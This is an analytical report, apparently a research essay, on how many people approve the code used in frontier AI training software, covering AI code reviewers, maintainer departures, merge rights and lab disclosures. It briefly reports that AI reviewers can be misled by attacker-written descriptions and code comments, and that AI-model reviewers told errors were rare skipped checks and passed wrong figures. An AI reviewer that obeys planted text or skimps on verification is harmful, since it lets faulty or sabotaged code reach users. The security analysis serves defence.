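The share of pull requests with a silent approval stayed near 50%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A covering set based on approvals would have made reviewers look more productive, although they were doing no more substantive reviewing.

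Reverts became slightly less common as a share of pull requests, and authors didn't have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. But He and colleagues point out that these measures of code quality miss many defects. In training software, a small mistake in a gradient may not give anyone an obvious reason to revert the change.

The company's engineers also had a target to meet and could route changes around human reviewers, whereas maintainers of an open-source project such as PyTorch can leave a stranger's pull request unanswered. A surge in AI-written code may therefore lead to longer review queues in open-source projects rather than more silent approvals. JAX limits the number of such submissions by banning agents that submit pull requests on their own.

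### What AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues used the bugs they had collected to test AI reviewers. They gave an agent a copy of the project and the change that had introduced a bug, without telling it about the bug, and checked whether any of its five most important comments identified it. The open-source part of the test has 1,000 changes from 98 projects.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. If people catch half of all bugs and the model catches 64.2% of the rest, together they catch 82.1% (50% + 0.5 × 64.2%). AI review is improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, five months before Opus 5, found 47.7%.

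These figures are strong evidence that AI reviewers find ordinary bugs that people miss. People's odds of catching a severe bug were less than half those of AI reviewers, though people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. The test doesn't measure how many false alarms AI reviewers raise, and it includes only bugs that people eventually found.

Kernels and compilers are probably harder for the models to review. The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two very large company repositories, partly because finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. A race condition in an attention kernel is that kind of bug, since finding it requires knowing how several groups of threads interact. The models also rarely ran the code, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10%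 of its steps. None of the projects was chosen for being written mainly in C++ or CUDA, the languages of many kernels.

AI review is also vulnerable to sabotage. Yang and colleagues describe agents that believed misleading descriptions and code comments, which an attacker can write on purpose. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which warning AI reviewers about misleading information didn't solve the problem, but removing the information did. A project could have its AI reviewer read the code before seeing the author's explanation.

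The combined figure of 82.1% also holds only if people keep checking as carefully as before. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently AI models, checked drafts for a wrong figure. Some were told that only 3% of the drafts had errors, when the true rate was 30%. These reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let the wrong figure through in nine. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. People may well also check less when they trust an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but not a greater number of serious ones.

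An AI reviewer makes sense for PyTorch or Triton as an addition to the required approval, because it can examine every change, including those that maintainers approve without comment. But if several projects use the same model, it may miss the same kind of bug in all of them. AI reviews may reduce the number of bugs, but Scorecard doesn't count them because they don't give a project a second person who understands the change.

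### Proofs in place of reviewers

A mathematical proof can replace part of a review. The programmer writes a specification, which states exactly what the code must do, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof that the code meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing such proofs because the checker rejects any invalid one and the AI has to try again, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof.

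Proving software correct has long taken too much work for most programs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proof of correctness is eight times as long as the compiler itself. AI could reduce that work. Dafny, a programming language for writing verified software, automates much of it, but programmers often still have to add logical hints. A tool called dafny-annotator uses a language model to add these hints.

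CompCert is an encouraging precedent for Triton, since both translate programs into a lower-level language. A proof that Triton preserves a program's meaning would rule out the layout errors that can make a thread read the wrong number. But Triton changes constantly, and every change to a proven step would need a new proof. It may be easier to verify each compiled kernel separately.

Kernels are also harder to specify and prove correct than many other programs. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once, so a proof would have to cover every order in which they might read and write shared data. A proof that a kernel never reads outside its memory doesn't show that it computes attention correctly. Attention has a short formula, but a specification must also state how much rounding error is acceptable, and an error that is harmless in one step may cause problems over a whole training run.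 On Nvidia chips, the proof would also have to assume that ptxas works correctly, and outsiders can't inspect its code.

Someone still has to approve the specification. It should be much shorter than the kernel, so more people could review it, but an error in the specification would let the checker accept a faulty kernel. The permitted set for a proven kernel would therefore have to include everyone who may change the specification, the proof checker or the rule that requires the proof.

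## What happens when maintainers leave or employers withdraw

Careful review also depends on the reviewers staying. A project with a low bus factor should run into trouble when a few people leave. Enough open-source projects have lost their main developers to test that prediction, though most were much smaller than PyTorch.

### Projects that lost all their main developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, 2019) examined the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They used Avelino's algorithm to find each project's main developers once a year, then looked for cases in which all of them had made their last commit at least a year before the project's latest one. This happened in 315 projects, or 16%.

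Projects with a bus factor of 1 accounted for 57% of the sample and 66% of the losses, so they lost their main developers only about one and a half times as often as the rest. A high bus factor seems to offer more protection, since only two projects that scored above four lost all their main developers, but few projects scored that high.

Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one other person began doing enough work to count as a main developer. In 86% of recoveries, exactly one person did so. The new main developers had contributed before the loss in 52% of the recovered projects, were newcomers in 41%, and included both in the rest. The new developer arrived within a year in 64% of cases, but some projects waited three years or more.

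The true recovery rate could be higher or lower than 41%. Avelino and colleagues counted a project as unrecovered even if occasional contributors kept fixing bugs. The median unrecovered project gained 126 commits after the loss, compared with 505 for the median recovered project. But they also excluded projects whose descriptions called them unmaintained, which probably made recovery look more common than it is.

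Having many contributors didn't help projects recover from losing their main developers. Projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers at the time of the loss, compared with 47 for those that didn't. The recovered projects were also about a year younger, so the others may have been closer to the end of their useful lives.

Of the 33 new main developers who answered a survey, 17 said they stepped in because they used the software themselves. AI laboratories would have the same motive if FlashAttention lost its core team, and they could pay someone to do the work. But they could also fix only their private copies, which would not help other users. Five survey respondents had trouble getting access to their project's main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had disappeared.

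### Why an employer's withdrawal is different

News of a maintainer's departure rarely makes clear what the project has lost. The effects depend on whether the maintainer stays involved and whether colleagues leave at the same time.

| Event | Knowledge of the code | Merge rights |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer changes jobs but stays involved | Remains, if the new employer allows time for the work | Usually remain, if the project grants them to individuals |
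| A maintainer leaves the project | Goes with that person | May remain on an unused account |
| An employer withdraws its team | Much of it may go at once | May remain with people who no longer have time to review |

Suppose ten engineers each do a tenth of a project's work, and nine of them work for the same company. The bus factor by share of contributions is 5, higher than in most projects, but the elephant factor is 1. If each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least five leave is about 3%. If the company has a 5% chance of disbanding its team in the same year, that is the larger risk, and it would remove nine people instead of five, leaving one engineer to train all the successors.

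These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the actual ones for AI training software. Theano's history shows that the risk is real.

### The end of Theano

Theano was an early framework that, like JAX today, compiled mathematical expressions written in Python into fast code. Its development was centred at MILA, a machine-learning institute at the Université de Montréal, but people elsewhere worked on it too. The paper *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) lists authors at Stony Brook University, Cambridge and a technical university in Moscow, among others. In announcing the first release candidate for version 1.0, the developers thanked more than 40 contributors (Theano).

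On 28 September 2017, Pascal Lamblin told users that development of Theano would end after version 1.0. A reply on the mailing list, *I understand that MILA has found that it doesn't need to continue*, preserves the announcement. MILA promised only one more year of minimal maintenance. Lamblin pointed to changes in the software available for deep learning research, so the institute seems to have stopped because it no longer needed its own framework, not because it lacked people who understood the code.

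Neither Theano's recent activity nor its number of contributors would have given much warning. Version 0.9.0 had come out six months earlier, and the release announcement described new indexing features and better tools for measuring GPU performance. Outside contributors were free to continue because the code remained public, but running a project takes far more time than sending occasional fixes.

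Theano's users had a year to move to another framework. That is longer than a training run such as Beam's, which took three weeks, but short for a laboratory with years of code written for one framework. If Google lost interest in XLA, its partners would face a harder problem than Theano's users, because they would also have to replace Google's internal tests and the only people who can give final approval.

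### PyTorch after Soumith Chintala

Chintala led PyTorch for almost eight years. According to the farewell post, Chintala and a manager at Meta began planning the exit in November 2024, a year before Chintala announced it. By August 2025, the team was solving difficult technical and organisational problems without Chintala's help, and Chintala considered seven colleagues ready to take over. Chintala had stepped down once before, in the early 2020s, to work on robotics, but came back when three other colleagues left.

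Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reported that Chintala became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026. The core maintainers didn't vote to make Alban Desmaison their lead until May. For about four months, an executive at another AI company therefore had the final say in PyTorch's technical disputes, which PyTorch's rules allow.

PyTorch's output doesn't seem to have suffered. PyTorch Foundation (2026) counts four releases in 2025, versions 2.6 to 2.9, and five more came out by September 2026. Version 2.14 had fewer commits than 2.10, but the releases were closer together. If version 2.10 took three months of work and 2.14 took two, commits rose slightly, from about 1,400 a month to 1,500.

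This is weak evidence about the effect of losing Chintala, whose main job by then was to lead the project. The loss of a good leader might show up years later, in poor decisions about what to build. AI coding tools may also have raised the number of commits enough to hide a decline, and there are no published figures for review times before and after he left. The smooth handover shows that a project can replace its most prominent person if it has a year to prepare and a large team to choose from. But most of the team worked for Meta, so the plan offered little protection against Meta withdrawing its funding.

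### DeepSpeed without most of its founders

DeepSpeed, a library that divides the training of large models among many GPUs, began at Microsoft, but several of its founders have since left the company. Olatunji Ruwase, a co-founder who once led the project, now works for Snowflake, a data company, according to Snowflake's *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase*. So does Jeff Rasley, another co-founder and DeepSpeed's top contributor, according to Snowflake's *Jeff Rasley*. A third founder, Junhua Wang, is now a vice president at Alibaba Cloud and sits on the board that oversees PyTorch's finances and membership, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board*.

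Microsoft's own DeepSpeed team appears to have shrunk. An early copy of its team page (Microsoft, *DeepSpeed*) lists seven people, with Ruwase as team lead. A later copy (Microsoft) lists four, without Ruwase. Such pages are often out of date, so they don't establish how many people Microsoft still pays to work on DeepSpeed.

The project has nevertheless stayed active. Navigara's *DeepSpeed* (2026), an analysis of its commits since January 2025, counts five active engineers in November 2026, up from four at the start. By Navigara's own measure of output, each now produces about six times as much. Some of the increase probably comes from AI, since two of the most important commits name the coding tool Cursor as a co-author. Some of the founders may have left Microsoft before the data begin, in which case the analysis can't show how much their departure slowed the project.

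The DeepSpeed commits that Navigara rates as most important come mainly from three people, who signed them with email addresses at Anyscale, Intel and Snowflake. DeepSpeed therefore seems to depend less on one employer than it did when Microsoft ran it, but it still depends on very few people. Masahiro Tanaka made 33% of the commits. If the six engineers Navigara has counted since 2025 made the rest, the bus factor by share of contributions is 2 or 3.

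DeepSpeed has benefited from Ruwase's continued involvement after changing jobs. In October 2026, while working for Snowflake, Ruwase fixed an error in how DeepSpeed handled infinite or invalid gradients. DeepSpeed marked such a gradient with −1 but squared this marker when it combined several groups of gradients. The result, 1, looked like an ordinary value, so training could continue with a faulty update. A successor with less experience of the code might have taken much longer to find the error.

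An employer that withdraws can also take its test machines with it. As of November 2026, DeepSpeed had disabled three of its automated test workflows. The job that ran the full test suite had a three-hour limit, although the same tests had taken nearly four hours on a separate machine. Nothing in the record connects these problems with Microsoft, but a small team without a main sponsor may struggle to maintain automated tests.

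### Maintainers hired by AI laboratories

OpenAI built much of the Triton team by hiring people who already knew related code. According to Nvidia's biographies, Peter Bell had specialised in PyTorch's compiler and Thomas Raoux had led development of Intel's GPU compiler. The biographies don't date these moves, so they may not be recent.

Such hiring can improve a project and still make it more dependent on one company. If four maintainers with different employers share the work equally, the effective number of employers is 4. If one of those employers hires two of the other maintainers, its employees do three-quarters of the work and the effective number drops to 1.6. The bus factor stays at 2 because the same four people do the same work.

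Moves away from Meta have had the opposite effect on PyTorch. Thinking Machines Lab employs two of the seven people who were core maintainers at version 2.6, but it is a less stable employer than Meta. 4o4-ai's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* says it has around 140 staff, and The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that Meta hired five of Thinking Machines' founding members in the spring of 2026.

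The Next Web reported that Andrew Tulloch left Meta for Anthropic. Chintala's farewell post names Tulloch among the people who became important to PyTorch, but there is no sign that he recently approved changes to it. An analyst can check the merge rules before concluding that a well-known engineer's new job changes who controls the code.

JAX has been more stable, at least among its founders. Frostig writes on a personal website, *Roy Frostig*, that the colleagues who created JAX in 2017 are still working on it, and lists Google DeepMind as employer. A founder who left Google would probably lose the ability to give final approval, because that takes place in Google's internal systems, whereas a PyTorch maintainer can change employers and keep it.

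Google let François Chollet keep a leading role in Keras, the library he created for building models on top of JAX, PyTorch or TensorFlow, when he left the company in November 2024. Jia and Amatriain (2024) wrote in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet* that he would continue to contribute to Keras and oversee its plans.

### What projects can do

**Naming successors** takes senior people's time, but adds no salaries if the successors already work on the project. Chintala's two exits are the best evidence for this approach here, although it was Chintala who judged the second a success. The survival study supports it indirectly, since earlier contributors helped rescue more than half of the projects that recovered. FlashAttention would have fewer candidates than PyTorch did. Its successors would need to practise reviewing the core kernels while the current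 experts are still there to correct them.

**Paying maintainers through several employers** is the most expensive remedy, because each extra maintainer needs a specialist's salary, but it is the only one here that directly addresses an elephant factor of 1. In the example of ten engineers, suppose two companies employed five each, and each had an independent 5% chance of withdrawing. The chance of losing at least one team would be nearly 10%, but the chance of losing both would be only 0.25%, so the project would have more frequent setbacks but a much lower risk of collapse. DeepSpeed's survival fits this reasoning, though its developers ended up at different employers by changing jobs, not through any plan.

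**Foundations** can hold a project's name and accounts so that no single company owns them. DeepSpeed has joined two, LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation, and its code has moved from Microsoft's GitHub account to its own (LF AI & Data's *DeepSpeed Home*). Its developers have also removed Microsoft's copyright line from the instructions they give to AI coding agents (Wang and Ruwase, *Remove Microsoft Corporation copyright from AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md*). Such changes make it easier for others to continue a project if a company leaves, but the people who write the most important code still work for companies.

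A foundation can also become inactive. Avelino and colleagues describe the Point Cloud Library, software for processing 3D scans that had six main developers and funding from a nonprofit. Five of the six had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The nonprofit stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. Foundation money is therefore most useful if it pays for specific maintainers over several years, and the foundation needs more than one source of income.

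**Documentation** takes little effort, but there is little evidence that it is enough. When Avelino and colleagues asked new main developers what had helped them, 12 of the 29 who answered mentioned friendly and active maintainers. Documentation isn't among the answer categories they report. For kernels, a simple version that people can run may be more useful than a written explanation. One recent change to DeepSpeed included a plain PyTorch version of every new kernel, which programmers can use as a guide and the tests use to check the fast version. A successor can change the fast kernel and immediately check whether the results still agree, although such a test won't catch every timing error.

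**Removing unused merge rights** takes almost no effort and reduces the number of accounts an attacker could take over, though it doesn't preserve any knowledge. A project should first make sure that at least two active people can grant rights and publish releases, or a single departure could leave no one able to do either. FlashAttention-2's package, for example, had only one account that could publish it.

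It is hard to tell when a maintainer has left for good. *Myth* (2024) summarises a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break, 45% stopped contributing for a year or more, and those who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Avelino and colleagues tested several cutoffs on their own data and found that a limit of three months without a commit would have wrongly classed 62% of main developers as gone at some point, compared with 18% for one year and 5% for two years. These figures don't include reviewing, so a project should count approvals as activity too. It could then suspend merge rights after a year of inactivity and restore them quickly when someone returns, after confirming their identity.

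## Estimating how many people approve the code in most frontier training jobs

No laboratory publishes the names of the people who approved the code in its training runs, so outsiders can only estimate their number. Public records are consistent with about 9 to 60 approvers across PyTorch, Triton and FlashAttention for a job built on PyTorch. The records give no upper limit for a JAX job, because Google doesn't publish who approves changes to JAX and XLA.

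### The procedure

1. Define "most", by number of jobs or by compute.
2. List the software that each job loads, with versions.
3. Remove the parts that the laboratory has replaced with its own code.
4. Find the covering set and the permitted set for what remains of each component.
5. Merge the lists, so that a person who approves changes to two projects counts once.
6. Add the people who approve changes to the laboratory's own code.

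The first step matters because training jobs differ greatly in size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. Each is half of the total by number of jobs, but the larger used about 90% of the compute. Laboratories also run many small experiments, which would make up most of a count of jobs. Compute is the better basis if the concern is a flaw in the most capable models.

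For the second step, an engineer inside a laboratory can print the list of packages and libraries that a running job has loaded. Outsiders have to piece it together, and it includes more than a framework, a compiler and kernels. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* recommends five more components: Pathways to coordinate the chips, Orbax to save the model's state, Flax to define the model, Optax for the optimizer and Grain to supply the data. If each brought in two new approvers, they would add ten people. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also needs software that runs the model to produce its attempts. Every job also depends on an operating system and drivers, so the analyst has to end the list somewhere.

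Code that a laboratory has replaced must be excluded before calculating the covering set, because excluding it can make the set larger. Suppose A approves 60 of a framework's 100 changes, all in its communication code, and four other people approve ten each. The covering set is three people, A and two others, who together approve 80 changes. If a laboratory has written its own communication code, A's changes are excluded and 40 remain. Three of the other reviewers approve only 30 of these, or 75%, which is too few, so the set grows to four even though the job runs less of the framework.

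Each component needs its own covering set. In two months, PyTorch merges about 3,000 changes, Triton perhaps 200 and FlashAttention a few dozen. If an analyst pooled these changes, Triton and FlashAttention would make up less than a tenth of the total, so the covering set could reach 80% without including anyone who reviews either project.

A count of the people permitted to approve code needs a date and a check for approvals made outside the published rules. PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules (#71514)* introduced rules for three groups of folders, with one or two reviewers for each and five people in total. Later rules from the same year named 49. Using five as the number of people who could approve PyTorch code would have been badly misleading, because the first rules covered only changes that could merge on GitHub before entering Meta's own copy.

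### Which developers use which framework

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) identifies the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It doesn't yet cover the leading Chinese laboratories, and an analyst would have to find out separately which frameworks those laboratories use.

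| Developer | Framework | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PyTorch, with its own training software | Stated for gpt-oss, inferred for newer models |
| Google DeepMind | JAX | Stated for Gemini 3, inferred for newer models |
| Anthropic | PyTorch and JAX | Stated for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, inferred for newer models |
| SpaceXAI | JAX, with private changes | Inferred from job postings |
| Meta | PyTorch | Inferred from its work on PyTorch and its own version of Triton |

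OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss names PyTorch, "Flash Attention algorithms" and Triton kernels, and links to the kernels in Triton's public repository. The card doesn't establish that OpenAI used Tri Dao's library, since anyone can implement the algorithm. The gpt-oss models also add a learned term to the denominator of softmax, which makes a custom attention kernel plausible. The evidence for later models is thinner. OpenAI's job posting *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems* lists PyTorch, but a list of desired skills doesn't show what a particular run used.

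Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX as software, and its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists JAX and Pathways.

Anthropic (2026) names PyTorch, JAX and Triton in its summaries of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, released in June and July 2026, but doesn't say what each was used for. It doesn't name them in its summaries of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or of the models it released in September and October. In *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, a job posting for the team that trains its production models, Anthropic asks for expertise in JAX, TPUs, PyTorch or large distributed systems, which is consistent with using either JAX or PyTorch.

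The evidence that SpaceXAI uses JAX comes from job postings. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, JAX & Compiler* (2026) was for someone to develop "in-house JAX or compiler/runtime features" for large training runs on Nvidia's Hopper and Grace Blackwell chips. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a posting for work on its reinforcement learning framework, lists Python, JAX, Rust and C++. But another SpaceXAI posting, for work on the software that runs models during reinforcement learning, mentions both PyTorch and JAX, so the company may use both.

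If the five developers did equal amounts of training, PyTorch and JAX would each be used by two of them, and Anthropic's choice would determine which framework was used for most of the compute. If Anthropic's largest jobs depended on both frameworks, most of the compute would depend on each of them. The real shares are unequal, but Epoch AI's figures can't show which framework is used for most training compute, because they combine training with research and serving users. Epoch also considers its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain.

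Triton may be used by four of the five developers, more than either PyTorch or JAX. OpenAI and Anthropic mention it, Meta maintains its own version, and SpaceXAI's jobs on Nvidia chips probably use it through OpenXLA. Triton's eight core maintainers could therefore have more influence over frontier training as a whole than the much larger group that approves changes to PyTorch.

Which reviewers a training job relies on also depends on the chip. Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, include both JAX and PyTorch in the software for Google's Ironwood TPU, with XLA as the compiler. A PyTorch job on TPUs would rely on XLA's reviewers inside Google, while the same model code on Nvidia chips would rely on Triton's reviewers.

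### An illustrative total

In an invented example, the covering sets are 25 people for the framework, 8 for the compiler and 3 for the kernel library, and four people appear on two of the lists. The total is 25 + 8 + 3 − 4 = 32 people.

The 80% cutoff is a choice, and the total is sensitive to it. To see how sensitive, assume that within each project every reviewer approves a fixed percentage fewer changes than the next most active one. If *n* people cover 80% of the changes, the number needed to cover a share *s* is then:

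k = n × ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(0.2)

For the framework, this gives 11 people at 50% (25 × 0.431, rounded up) and 47 people at 95% (25 × 1.861, rounded up). The table is based on the assumption that the number of people counted twice rises in proportion.

| Share of changes | Framework | Compiler | Kernels | Counted twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 80% | 25 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
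| 95% | 47 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 60 |

Going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the total, because it brings in people who each approve only a few changes. In a real project, the increase could be larger if dozens of people approve one or two changes a year, or smaller if the rules allow only eight people to approve changes.

Counting only people who approve code that runs in training usually shrinks the framework's set more than the other components' sets, because frameworks also contain code for phones, data formats and other chips. If the three sets shrank to 10, 6 and 3 people, with two people each in two sets, the total would fall from 32 to 17.

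The laboratories' own approvers raise the total for each job but are not shared between companies. If two laboratories each had 15 people approving their private code, each job would depend on 47 people and the two jobs together on 62. Only the original 32 could affect both. The shared count is therefore the relevant one for the risk that one mistake reaches several competitors at once, while the total for each job shows how many people a single company relies on.

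### What public records allow

PyTorch's maintainer list for version 2.6 has 57 names. If only they approved changes, the covering set would have at most 46 people, and it would reach 46 only if all 57 approved the same number of changes. People rarely share reviewing so evenly, and some of the 57 look after parts that few contributors touch, so the true figure is probably well below 46.

Reviewers' limited time sets a rough minimum on how many people approve 80% of PyTorch's changes. PyTorch merged about 50 changes a day before version 2.14, or 350 a week, and 80% of that is 280. If nobody approves more than 40 changes a week, at least seven people must approve those 280. If the limit is 20, which would leave more time to read each change, the minimum is 14. Someone who approves changes without reading them could exceed either limit.

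If only Triton's eight core maintainers approve changes, at most seven people are needed to cover 80% of them. For FlashAttention, at most eight of the people who opened the pull requests counted in August 2025 had a formal role in the project. If only they approve changes, the maximum is also seven. Both projects merge few enough changes that one very active reviewer could cover 80%.

| People needed for 80% of changes | PyTorch job on Nvidia GPUs | JAX job |
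|---|---|---|
| Framework | 7 to 46 | At least 7, including XLA and Pallas |
| Compiler | 1 to 7 (Triton) | Included above |
| Attention kernels | 1 to 7 (FlashAttention) | Included above |
| Total | 9 to 60 | At least 7 |
| Nvidia's own libraries | Unknown | Unknown, if the job uses GPUs |
| Laboratory's own code | Unknown | Unknown |

The range for PyTorch assumes that no one approves code for more than one of the projects, and neither end is a firm bound. Counting Meta's superuser team or the reviewers in Meta's internal system could raise the upper end. The maintainer list has also changed since version 2.6.

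PyTorch 2.6 listed 21 people, including the core maintainers, for the four parts of PyTorch that training uses most. At most 17 of them would be needed to approve 80% of the changes, which lowers the upper estimate for all projects combined from 60 people to 31. The lower estimate drops to three, one person per project, because nobody has published how many changes those four parts receive.

JAX and XLA together had 17,450 commits in the year to late May 2026, or about 336 a week. With the same limit of 40 approvals per person a week, approving 80% of them takes at least seven people, as it does for PyTorch. This minimum is less reliable than PyTorch's because some of the commits may be automatic updates that no person examined.

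An analyst could find most of the missing figures for a PyTorch job in a few days from the approvals recorded in commit messages and on GitHub. Google would have to supply the same figures for JAX, and Nvidia would have to supply them for NCCL, cuBLAS and cuDNN.

### One harmful change may need only one approval

One maintainer's approval is enough in PyTorch, so an attacker doesn't need the consent of all, or even most, of the 32 people in the illustrative total.

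A harmful change to Triton needs two approvals to reach PyTorch's packages, because a PyTorch maintainer must also approve the new pinned version, though probably without reading the change. Anyone with write access to FlashAttention can commit directly, so a change there could need no approval. A partner's change to XLA needs a Google employee's consent as well as any approval by a co-maintainer.

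A larger number of accounts can make an attack easier. If each account has an independent 1% yearly risk of takeover, as in the earlier example, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one in a year is about 28% for 32 accounts, compared with 14% for 15. The permitted set therefore matters more than the covering set for the risk of account takeover.

### Do private copies make upstream approvers matter less?

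Laboratories can keep private forks, delay updates, and test each new version, which could make the upstream approvers less important than the totals suggest.

OpenAI has written a lot of its own training software. OpenAI's *Training* (2026) describes a team that designs the core distributed runtime for everything from early experiments to frontier-scale runs. Another team works on how chips communicate, how the model is divided up, and how runs recover from failures, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Platform Systems*. This software does much of the same work as PyTorch's distributed module, so some of the module's nine maintainers may have little influence on OpenAI's largest jobs. OpenAI is also developing Triton and a backend for its own chips, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Triton Compiler*.

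Anthropic writes kernels for both GPUs and TPUs. Its job posting *Performance Engineer, GPU* mentions custom kernels for new number formats and the joint design of attention methods and algorithms for future hardware. Its posting for a TPU kernel engineer covers research, training and running finished models. A laboratory that replaces FlashAttention with its own kernel no longer depends on FlashAttention's reviewers for that operation, though it might still depend on the reviewers of Triton's or Nvidia's compiler.

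If a laboratory forks PyTorch and rewrites 5% of it, the people who approved the other 95% still belong in the count. The fork adds the people who approve the laboratory's changes and removes only the PyTorch reviewers who approved nothing outside the rewritten part.

In some cases the two groups overlap. At least four of Triton's eight core maintainers work for OpenAI, so when OpenAI imports a new Triton version, the people who review it may already have reviewed the code as maintainers. Google's internal XLA repository is the authoritative one, so Google's training jobs may not need to import XLA from anywhere.

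Waiting to install an update gives other users time to find problems. Andres Freund exposed the xz backdoor five weeks after the first release that contained it, so a company that waited two months to update would have avoided it. This protection depends on others running the new version first, so it disappears if every large user waits.

Suppose half of the harmful changes that pass upstream review are discovered during the delay, and the laboratory's tests catch half of the rest. A quarter would still get through. The true share could be higher, because a flaw that has survived two months of public use is probably subtle, and subtle flaws are also the hardest for tests to catch.

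The objection is right that good internal checks reduce what any one upstream approver can do to a training run. But it is mostly wrong about the count. Unless the laboratory has written the code itself, those checks don't reduce the number of people who approved the upstream code in the run.

### Evidence that laboratories check what they import

Reflection AI's stored outputs and kernel comparisons are the clearest evidence that a laboratory tests updates to outside code. Meta has also described how it sorts and tests incoming changes to Triton. Neither example shows that a person reads every change.

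The other large developers have published less. OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a team that decides which changes can enter the final reinforcement learning run for its agent models, but doesn't mention whether the team reviews the code in new versions of PyTorch. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Productivity* asks for someone to speed up automated tests and guide testing strategy for the company's training and inference frameworks. The ideal candidate's instinct on seeing a colleague stumble is "clicking merge on the PR you've already written", but this is recruiting language and doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers merge without review.

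In its job listing for a *Software Engineer, Accelerator Build Infrastructure*, Anthropic asks for experience with complicated C and C++ builds and with tools such as Nix and Bazel. This suggests that Anthropic compiles at least some of its training software from source, which would make that software easier to inspect or alter. The listing doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic reads the changes made by upstream projects.

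Emergencies may weaken whatever checks exist. Anthropic warns in its job posting for pretraining engineers that the team handles production problems on evenings and weekends during launches. Reflection AI added fixes to its release branch during a training run. A fix made at night to restart thousands of idle chips probably gets less scrutiny than an ordinary change, although neither company has published figures on this.

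Cost is a poor reason not to read imported code. If the 2,995 commits in PyTorch 2.14 averaged 50 lines, reading them at 200 lines an hour would take about 750 hours, or roughly two engineers' full working time between releases. Those two engineers would cost up to $1 million a year in salary at the $380,000 to $500,000 that OpenAI offered for its platform role. An AI reviewer would be far cheaper, examining every commit for about $8,900 per release at the $2.97 per review that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5. It is harder to find people who can judge a difficult compiler change and aren't already working on the compiler.

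### What laboratories could disclose

A list of components with exact versions would be enough to determine which projects belong in the estimate. Some developers have published one. *Stronger Together (2023)* describes a language model trained on 384 A100 GPUs, links to the code of Megatron-DeepSpeed, DeepSpeed, PyTorch and apex (an Nvidia library), and gives the version numbers of PyTorch and CUDA. Marin, an open project that used JAX and TPUs to train a model with 32 billion parameters, records more. According to Google (2025), the project logs the code version, settings, data and results of every step so that outsiders can retrace the run.

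Commercial laboratories are unlikely to publish that much, and they wouldn't need to. For each major training run, a laboratory could report:

- the public projects it used, and the date of the last import from each;
- which parts of them it had replaced;
- the share of imported changes that a person read, that only an AI model reviewed, and that went through tests alone;
- how many of its own employees approved 80% of the changes to its private code, and how many had permission to approve them;
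- how many changes it made during the run, and how many of those skipped a normal check.

The first two items would show how many developers share each upstream project. The third would test the claim that internal review makes upstream approvers less important. The last two would give the laboratory's own part of the total without naming anyone.

Publishing exact software versions could help an attacker find a known flaw, and a list of custom kernels could reveal something about an unreleased model. Laboratories could avoid most of these risks by publishing after the training run ends, or by showing the records to an outside auditor who publishes only the totals. The auditor could also compare the reported shares with the import logs, which readers of a voluntary statement can't do.
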